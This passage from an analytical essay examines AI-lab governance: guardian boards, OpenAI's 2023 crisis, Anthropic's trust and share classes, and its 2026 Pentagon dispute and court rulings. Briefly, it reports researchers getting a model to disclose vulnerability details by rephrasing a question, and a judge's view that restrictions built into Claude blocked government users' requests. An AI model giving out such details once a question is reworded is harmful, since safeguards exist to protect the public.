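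Weiss makes a similar point in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, which examines why startups rarely give control to outsiders. Founders, investors or both normally hold control, and this helps people with different skills, time horizons and appetites for risk to trust one another. Their power is partly formal, such as board seats and vetoes, and partly informal, because the company needs their money, computing power or knowledge. Outside guardians have only formal power. Even if they want what is best for the public, they may give in when the company would otherwise fail and leave the field to others.

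Weiss also doubts that guardians would always know when to act. A company may release a dangerous model because its executives put revenue first, or because they failed to notice the danger. Guardians with no financial stake can correct executives who put revenue first, but they usually know less than the founders and are less likely to catch a danger the executives missed. In the earlier example of testers who want another month, a guardian can insist on the month only after learning that the testers asked for it.

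### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that the mission of "benefiting humanity" is so open-ended that no company can write a bonus or target that rewards guardians for pursuing it well, and investors cannot dismiss them for pursuing it badly. Little therefore restrains guardians who become absorbed in one cause or misjudge how others will respond. They may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble."

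The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of finances and operations. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission.

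Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised boycotts, and an activist investor got involved. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth, and that its chief executive resigned. Unilever had other troubles in those years, including a failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the dispute cannot account for all of this. The directors had meant to end sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, but their decision led Unilever in 2022 to give the licensee everything it needed to continue those sales in perpetuity.

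Fried and Reiter found only three companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, where guardians can override investors in pursuit of a mission sharply at odds with profit. Patagonia and Bosch also belong to mission-bound bodies but have no outside investors to override. The charities that control Hershey and Novo Nordisk have missions that fit well with making money. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

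Two public breakdowns among three companies may overstate how often mission-bound boards and trusts fail, because the disputes they win quietly do not make the news. The directors of Ben & Jerry's, for example, may have influenced Unilever many times in those twenty years.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full formal control of the company, and investors had no seat on it. Its six members were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, served as interim chief executive for the weekend, and the board then replaced her with Emmett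 Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.

Microsoft had invested $10 billion that January but could not veto Altman's dismissal. However, OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models, so Microsoft could continue much of the work if it had OpenAI's staff. On Monday Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, with jobs for any colleagues who followed them. Most of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back.

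The employees could make this threat because OpenAI needed them, could not replace them, and had every reason to believe they would leave. Suppose the directors cared only about the mission. Let A be how well OpenAI would serve it under Altman, B how well it would do so under a successor if the staff stayed, and L the result if the staff moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit would oversee them. If p is the chance of a walkout, dismissing Altman serves the mission when

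(1 − p)B + pL > A, or p < (B − A)/(B − L).

With A = 5, B = 8 and L = 1, dismissal makes sense if the chance of a walkout is below 43%. After nine in ten employees had signed, that chance was probably far higher, so even directors indifferent to money would have reversed course. Weiss's argument about informal power fits these events closely.

The employees' motives are less clear. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and many would have lost a fortune if the company had collapsed. A financial motive would fit the superstakeholder theory. But the board had also told them almost nothing about why it had dismissed a popular chief executive, and even people without shares might have objected to that. The board might have kept p low enough to succeed if it had explained itself, found a permanent successor in advance and sounded out Microsoft.

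Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. The four did obtain some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. In March 2024, OpenAI reported that WilmerHale had found that the old board acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

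Fried and Reiter consider this a second case of double trouble. The dismissal nearly wiped out investors, and some of the researchers best known for caring about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing companies, so OpenAI may have ended up less safe. However, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. The new board oversaw that review and had an interest in a reassuring answer. But if the review was right, the old directors were mainly trying to replace an executive they could not rely on, and the episode is weaker evidence about guardians who pursue a safety mission too zealously.

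The mission-bound boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI each did something investors strongly opposed, which counts against the prediction that such boards will always defer to investors. Both boards lost to someone who controlled resources the business depended on. These cases suggest that mission-bound boards and trusts may resist rarely and abruptly, and that they will usually lose if they haven't secured the staff, money or computing power to carry out their decisions.

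Fortune (2026) quotes Fried as saying that OpenAI's current directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Their legal powers are similar, but the magazine reports that Altman selected them. They also know what happened to the directors who fired him in 2023, and are less likely to try it themselves.

### Whether benefit-corporation law helps the mission

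In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI uses public benefit corporation law backwards. Delaware wrote the law for businesses that start with profit and add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI started with the purpose and added profit. If stockholders in a business of the first kind complain that the directors gave up some profit, the directors can reply that the law required them to balance profit against the public purpose. OpenAI's directors can give the same reply when someone complains that they gave up some of the mission, so the law protects a move towards profit.

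Goldblatt sees two further problems. First, Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, as long as they were not disloyal or acting in bad faith. A company with a mission like OpenAI's most needs to police these decisions, because a director can approve a dangerous release through carelessness alone. Second, a judge can compare a sale price with what other buyers would have paid, but has no similar benchmark for judging a balance between profit and the good of humanity.

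Weiss thinks the choice of legal form matters less. Directors of ordinary Delaware corporations can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will pay off in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess them. Investors in startups also rarely sue, because they fear it would hurt their reputations. On this view, directors don't need the special form to favour either profit or safety.

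That answer works well for a company like Anthropic, which would otherwise have been an ordinary corporation, but less well for OpenAI, whose original nonprofit had no stockholders' returns to balance against the mission. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California also limits Goldblatt's argument, because it requires the company's directors to leave stockholders' interests out of decisions about safety and security. The argument applies best to decisions that OpenAI can treat as ordinary business, such as how much computing power safety researchers get. Goldblatt worries about steady commercial pressure on decisions like these, which may never come to a vote that a safety committee could block.

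### How Anthropic divides the votes

The designers of Anthropic's governance also worried about shareholders. Lawyers who drafted its Long-Term Benefit Trust explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees would, over time, gain the power to elect a majority of the board. The founders had no special voting power at that stage and got it only with the stock market listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

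Anthropic set out five classes of stock in its October 2026 filing.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, one share | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F, one share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
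| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's board has seven seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust fills four and the general vote fills three. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they decide all three of those seats. One of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three on its own.

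The founders vote their share as a group. Any four of the seven can direct it, and Lichtenberg explains that if no majority agrees, its votes follow those of Class A. New stock cannot dilute the founders' share. A founder who gave away 98% of their shares would keep a say, but one who sold too many or left Anthropic would lose their place in the group, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

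The listing also took away the investors' only board seat. Before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of preferred stock elected a third director, and the trust had the other four seats. The founders' share now determines who replaces that third director. Compared with the typical startup that Weiss describes, Anthropic has given outsiders more control over the board, but it has also given its founders most of the power that investors would normally share.

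### If the trust wanted to stop a release

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to hold back a new model and all seven founders want to release it. The trustees cannot directly forbid the release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives them no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise and choose directors who share their view.

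The board can order Dario Amodei to delay a release. If the three directors elected by the founders' share vote for release, the result depends on how the directors in the trust's four seats vote.

| The trust's seats | Vote for and against delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All four directors want a delay | 4–3 | Anthropic waits |
| Three want a delay and one does not | 3–4 | Anthropic releases the model |
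| Three want a delay and the fourth seat is empty | 3–3 | Amodei decides, under the tie-breaking rule in force before the listing |

The last row is realistic. According to loops, Jay Kreps gave up one of the trust's seats in May 2026, and the trust had still not filled it in early October. The trust therefore had the right to a majority but was not using it. If the board tied, the charter let the chief executive decide, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Outsiders can easily check whether all four seats are full, and a long vacancy suggests that the trustees don't expect to need their majority.

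If one of its directors sided with the founders, the trust could replace that director. But finding a good replacement could take weeks, and Anthropic could release the model in the meantime. This power is better suited to slow decisions, such as whether to build a data centre, than to an imminent release. Its usefulness also depends on what the directors know. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another reprint from Reuters, reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they would have to rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

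If Amodei refused to wait, the board could dismiss him, but Anthropic would then face the same problem as OpenAI in 2023, when Altman's dismissal almost caused a walkout. Anthropic's seven founders have worked together for years and run much of the company, including its computing and important parts of its research. A walkout led by all of them could be at least as damaging as the one at OpenAI would have been. If its directors were united, the trust would probably win a dispute over a short delay, because few people would resign over a month's wait, but it would probably lose a dispute that required it to replace the founders.

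The founders are in a much stronger position when they themselves want to wait. Amodei can delay a model without asking anyone, and public investors cannot vote him off the board. Ya Libnan gives two examples of Anthropic's restraint: its limited release of Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at cybersecurity, and its choice not to build image and video generators. The second is weak evidence that Anthropic gave up profit, since a company short of computing power may earn more by concentrating on fewer products.

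There is no public case of the trust overruling the founders. That might mean the trustees have agreed with every important decision, have persuaded the founders in private, or do not think they would win a dispute.

### What became of the investor override

An investor override is a rule that lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove the people appointed to protect a company's mission. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter wrote that Anthropic had one, a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of stockholders end its Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors the trust had appointed. They thought this would deter the trustees from doing too much but make them more likely to do too little. The full terms were not public, and AI Lab Watch had earlier complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders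 disliked.

loops looked for the override in the charter in force before the listing, but found only a provision that the trust's share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

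The filing keeps some form of override, but different people appear to control it. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, a type of stock that pays nothing and votes on only a few protected matters. If the override uses the general vote, public investors could not overrule the trust without the founders, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of that vote.

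Fried and Reiter's reassurance to investors therefore no longer holds in its original form. If the trustees did something very costly, public shareholders would have to hope that the founders and employees objected too. They might well do so, since both groups own a lot of Anthropic stock. The founders and employees are what the *Harvard Law Review* chapter calls superstakeholders, and they now hold the power to override the trustees. Anthropic's employees may be able to defeat their board by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's employees did.

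The employees' role in the override also gives the trust some protection. If the trustees held back a model that many of Anthropic's own researchers considered dangerous, founders who wanted to remove the trust might not get the votes they needed, because they would have to persuade the people best placed to judge whether the trust was right.

The founders' share disappears once their voting company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. KSL reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Class A shareholders would decide the three general seats for the first time, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. In October 2026, one of the trust's five seats was empty. The other four belonged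 to Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees choose new members by majority vote, so these four can decide whether the next one is a specialist in AI safety.

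## How government contracts affect limits on use

A bank that dislikes Anthropic's terms can do little more than buy from a competitor such as OpenAI. The US government can also regulate Anthropic, investigate it, refuse visas to its staff and order other companies to stop dealing with it. A developer deciding whether to refuse a government's demand therefore has to consider these possible responses as well as the loss of the contract.

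Let B be what the contract is worth to the developer, P what the developer would lose if the government punished it, and q the chance that the government does so and the courts let the punishment stand. Refusing then costs about

B + qP.

P is close to zero with an ordinary customer but can be many times B with a government, so even a small government contract can put heavy pressure on a developer's limits on use, meaning its rules about what customers may do with its models. Developers usually set these limits in a usage policy, which they can rewrite as easily as a safety framework.

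### Two earlier changes of policy

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then replaced the ban with narrower rules against using its models to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was already developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of 2024, it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

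In 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security.

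No official is known to have threatened either company. Both changes opened a large market and required only editing a web page, so ordinary commercial incentives are enough to explain them. But Google's stated reason, which resembles the argument developers give for racing at all, may also be sincere.

### What Anthropic refused

Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon comes from evidence described in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar agreements that summer.

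Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

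In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" term, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the developer's own limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put such a term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

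Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out.

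Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier threatens national security, which bars the supplier's products from covered government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflict, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second implies that the military cannot do without it.

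Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. In the same week, the company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. On the afternoon of 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which went much further than excluding Claude from military systems.

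The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How OpenAI's terms differed

Within hours of the designation, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, found this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's acceptance of "any lawful purpose", and suggested that the contract might only restate existing law and policy. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported more of the terms, and OpenAI published an excerpt, but the full contract is not public.

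| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI agreed in February |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | Any lawful purpose |
| Surveillance | An explicit ban on mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, defined by reference to existing law |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
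| Automated decisions about people | No separate exception | No high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scoring |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot see into or control | On cloud networks only, not on devices in the field |
| Enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own technical safeguards and staff with security clearances |

The two versions differ most in their wording on weapons. Anthropic's would prohibit a fully autonomous weapon even if the law and Pentagon policy allowed it. OpenAI's prohibits one only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion. The Pentagon can also rewrite the policy. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen its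 terms.

OpenAI may have more power to enforce its limits than Anthropic ever had. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or read the risk scores produced by the monitoring software in the government version of Claude, so it would probably never have found out if the Pentagon broke the terms. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safeguards and runs its models in the cloud, where a supplier can watch and intervene more easily. It is unclear whether OpenAI would ever block something the Pentagon considered lawful, and outsiders cannot check.

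The Pentagon had offered Anthropic a compromise that week that included some of the company's own language on surveillance and autonomy. An anonymous source familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that Anthropic thought the offer would still let the Pentagon set the restrictions aside when it considered this necessary. So the disagreement was more about who would decide when a limit applied than about which uses were wrong.

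OpenAI revised its agreement within days, after criticism from users and some of its own staff. Under the new language, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking people with personal data bought from commercial brokers. Such purchases are often legal, so the revision went beyond a promise to obey the law and met part of Amodei's objection. Altman said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract change before using the system. He admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The revision did not add a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

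Other companies accepted the government's terms too. xAI had already agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems. In April, *The Information* reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement stated that the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful operations. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX.

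Anthropic's refusal was unlikely to keep AI out of the uses it objected to, because several other suppliers were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. The refusal could still keep Claude out of those uses, and it drew public attention to the terms, which may have helped OpenAI get its revision.

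### What refusing cost

The contract was worth up to $100 million a year. Kahn cited reports that Anthropic expected at least $18 billion of revenue in 2026, so losing the contract would have cost it about half of one percent of that revenue. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent. If the loss is $3 billion and the measures have a one in four chance of surviving in court, the expected loss, qP, is $750 million, more than seven times the contract's maximum annual value.

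Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity could have done far more damage, because Anthropic depends for computing power on Amazon and Google, which both work for the military. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that month. Even a 2% chance of losing half that value to the ban would have been an expected loss of $3.8 billion. Many lawyers thought the ban plainly illegal, so the chance was low, but an executive could not treat it as zero.

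Some of the losses had already occurred by March. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic later said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

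Anthropic also gained users. The day after the designation, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. This was good publicity but a small offset, because at $20 a month Anthropic would need more than four million new subscribers to replace $1 billion of annual revenue.

The company kept growing very fast anyway. In May it raised money at two and a half times its February valuation, and its third-quarter revenue alone nearly matched the $18 billion Kahn had cited for the year. It might have grown even faster without the dispute. Its success is only weak evidence that the threat was empty, because a judge suspended the measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them.

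### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. One case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco and the other to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The case covered Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress passed that law because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, but not order contractors to stop unrelated business with that supplier.

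The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic couldn't do this. A deployed model does not change on its own, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon can test any new model before it replaces the old one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

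To prove retaliation for speech, a company must show that the law protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Lin thought the government had not proved this. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without trouble, the private negotiations had stayed polite, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memorandum justifying the designation complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that officials had punished Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond.

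The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, when it reviewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (No. 26-1049). Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a risk the law covered. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion, and that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

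Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The rulings are mostly compatible because they concern different measures. Under both, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run for it, but the White House cannot ban Claude across the government, and contractors can keep using it for unrelated work. After a ruling against the government, Emil Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

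The two courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive, which matters for predicting what will happen to the next company. If the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its refusal, as the majority in Washington held, any developer that insists on its own limits risks exclusion. If officials were angry mainly about the publicity, as Lin concluded, a developer could keep some limits by negotiating quietly. Michael's friendly email of 4 March supports Lin's reading because it suggests that the Pentagon might still have signed a contract after punishing the company in public. The other developers' agreements don't show which court is right, because those companies both accepted the general term and avoided a public fight.

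On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was also expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

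### The case against limits set by suppliers

The government's argument begins with accountability. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary of war, and Congress and the courts can restrain both, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company's terms forbid something the law allows, the company has in effect made a rule for the military that no legislature passed. The majority in Washington took this view when it wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

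Another, practical argument is that soldiers need to know in advance what their equipment will do, and that a vague limit can cause delay even if nobody enforces it. Katsas wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack could not rely on such a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

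Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Lin agreed that it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. These reasons do much less to justify telling every federal agency to drop Claude, or telling Amazon to stop dealing with Anthropic, since neither step makes a weapon more reliable.

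The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. After the designation, officials discussed using Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos, and the National Security Agency began deploying it, according to news reports that Lin cited. If the Pentagon feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation, it would have at least as much reason to fear this from OpenAI, which kept control of its safeguards and runs its models in the cloud. The Pentagon could reply that it worried less about OpenAI because the company had accepted its authority over lawful uses. That may be a fair reason to prefer OpenAI, but it is about authority rather than the security of the software.

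The accountability argument doesn't refute Amodei's point about the law either. A technology can make something harmful possible years before legislatures consider it. A supplier's refusal can prevent that use in the meantime, but only while its competitors also refuse or the customer has a reason to prefer its product. The main drawback is that a less scrupulous supplier could use the same freedom to impose limits that serve its own politics or business.

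The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group, warned that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. In the formula, the ruling raises q for every company that sells to the Pentagon. We should therefore expect developers to write fewer explicit limits into military contracts and to rely more on technical safeguards or on wording that repeats existing law. New contracts with explicit bans that go beyond the law would count against this prediction, and OpenAI's revised language on commercial data is already a partial exception.

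### Political retaliation as a business risk

When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it warned investors that its views could provoke political backlash, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The filing does not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, because customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

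The government had already done much of what Anthropic warned about in its filing, whereas many of the dangers companies list never happen. The filing also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possibility that regulators will examine the company's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Anthropic told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. A company that planned to give in would have had little reason to write that. Turning down a settlement that required it to drop one of its two exceptions would be better evidence of Anthropic's resolve.

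The filing also lists the possible return of export controls as a risk. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had taken this to the White House. Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, but it also sells rival models, so it stood to gain from Anthropic's trouble despite its stake in the company.

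Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model that writes secure code. If they were right, the government had singled Anthropic out. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. But a different department issued the order, and there is no public evidence that the contract dispute was the reason.

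In the Pentagon dispute, the government punished a developer for keeping a restriction. It imposed these controls because a model's safeguards seemed too weak, which puts pressure on developers' decisions about when a model is ready to release. The threat of losing a flagship product overnight should encourage them to test for longer, but only if they know what standard they have to meet. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding. A developer that expects punishment however careful it is has less reason to pay for an extra month of testing and more reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

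## Pressure from employees, customers and safety law

Outside military contracts, researchers can quit over a careless release, customers can leave, and officials can fine a developer under laws that define its duties in advance. The effect of each pressure on a developer's caution depends on how much the developer would lose by being careless and how likely anyone is to find out.

### When employees can force a change

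Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals will pay millions of dollars to hire them. Suppose a group of them makes a demand. Let R be what losing them would cost the company, p the chance that they leave if it refuses, and G the cost of giving them what they want. The company should give in if

p × R > G.

In the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI, p and R were both very high, but the employees wanted their chief executive back. Employees' leverage therefore does not always favour caution.

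Employees pushed for caution in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its AI. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own companies to refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. Employees of rival companies face far less antitrust risk in making a joint demand like this than their executives would in agreeing on the same limits.

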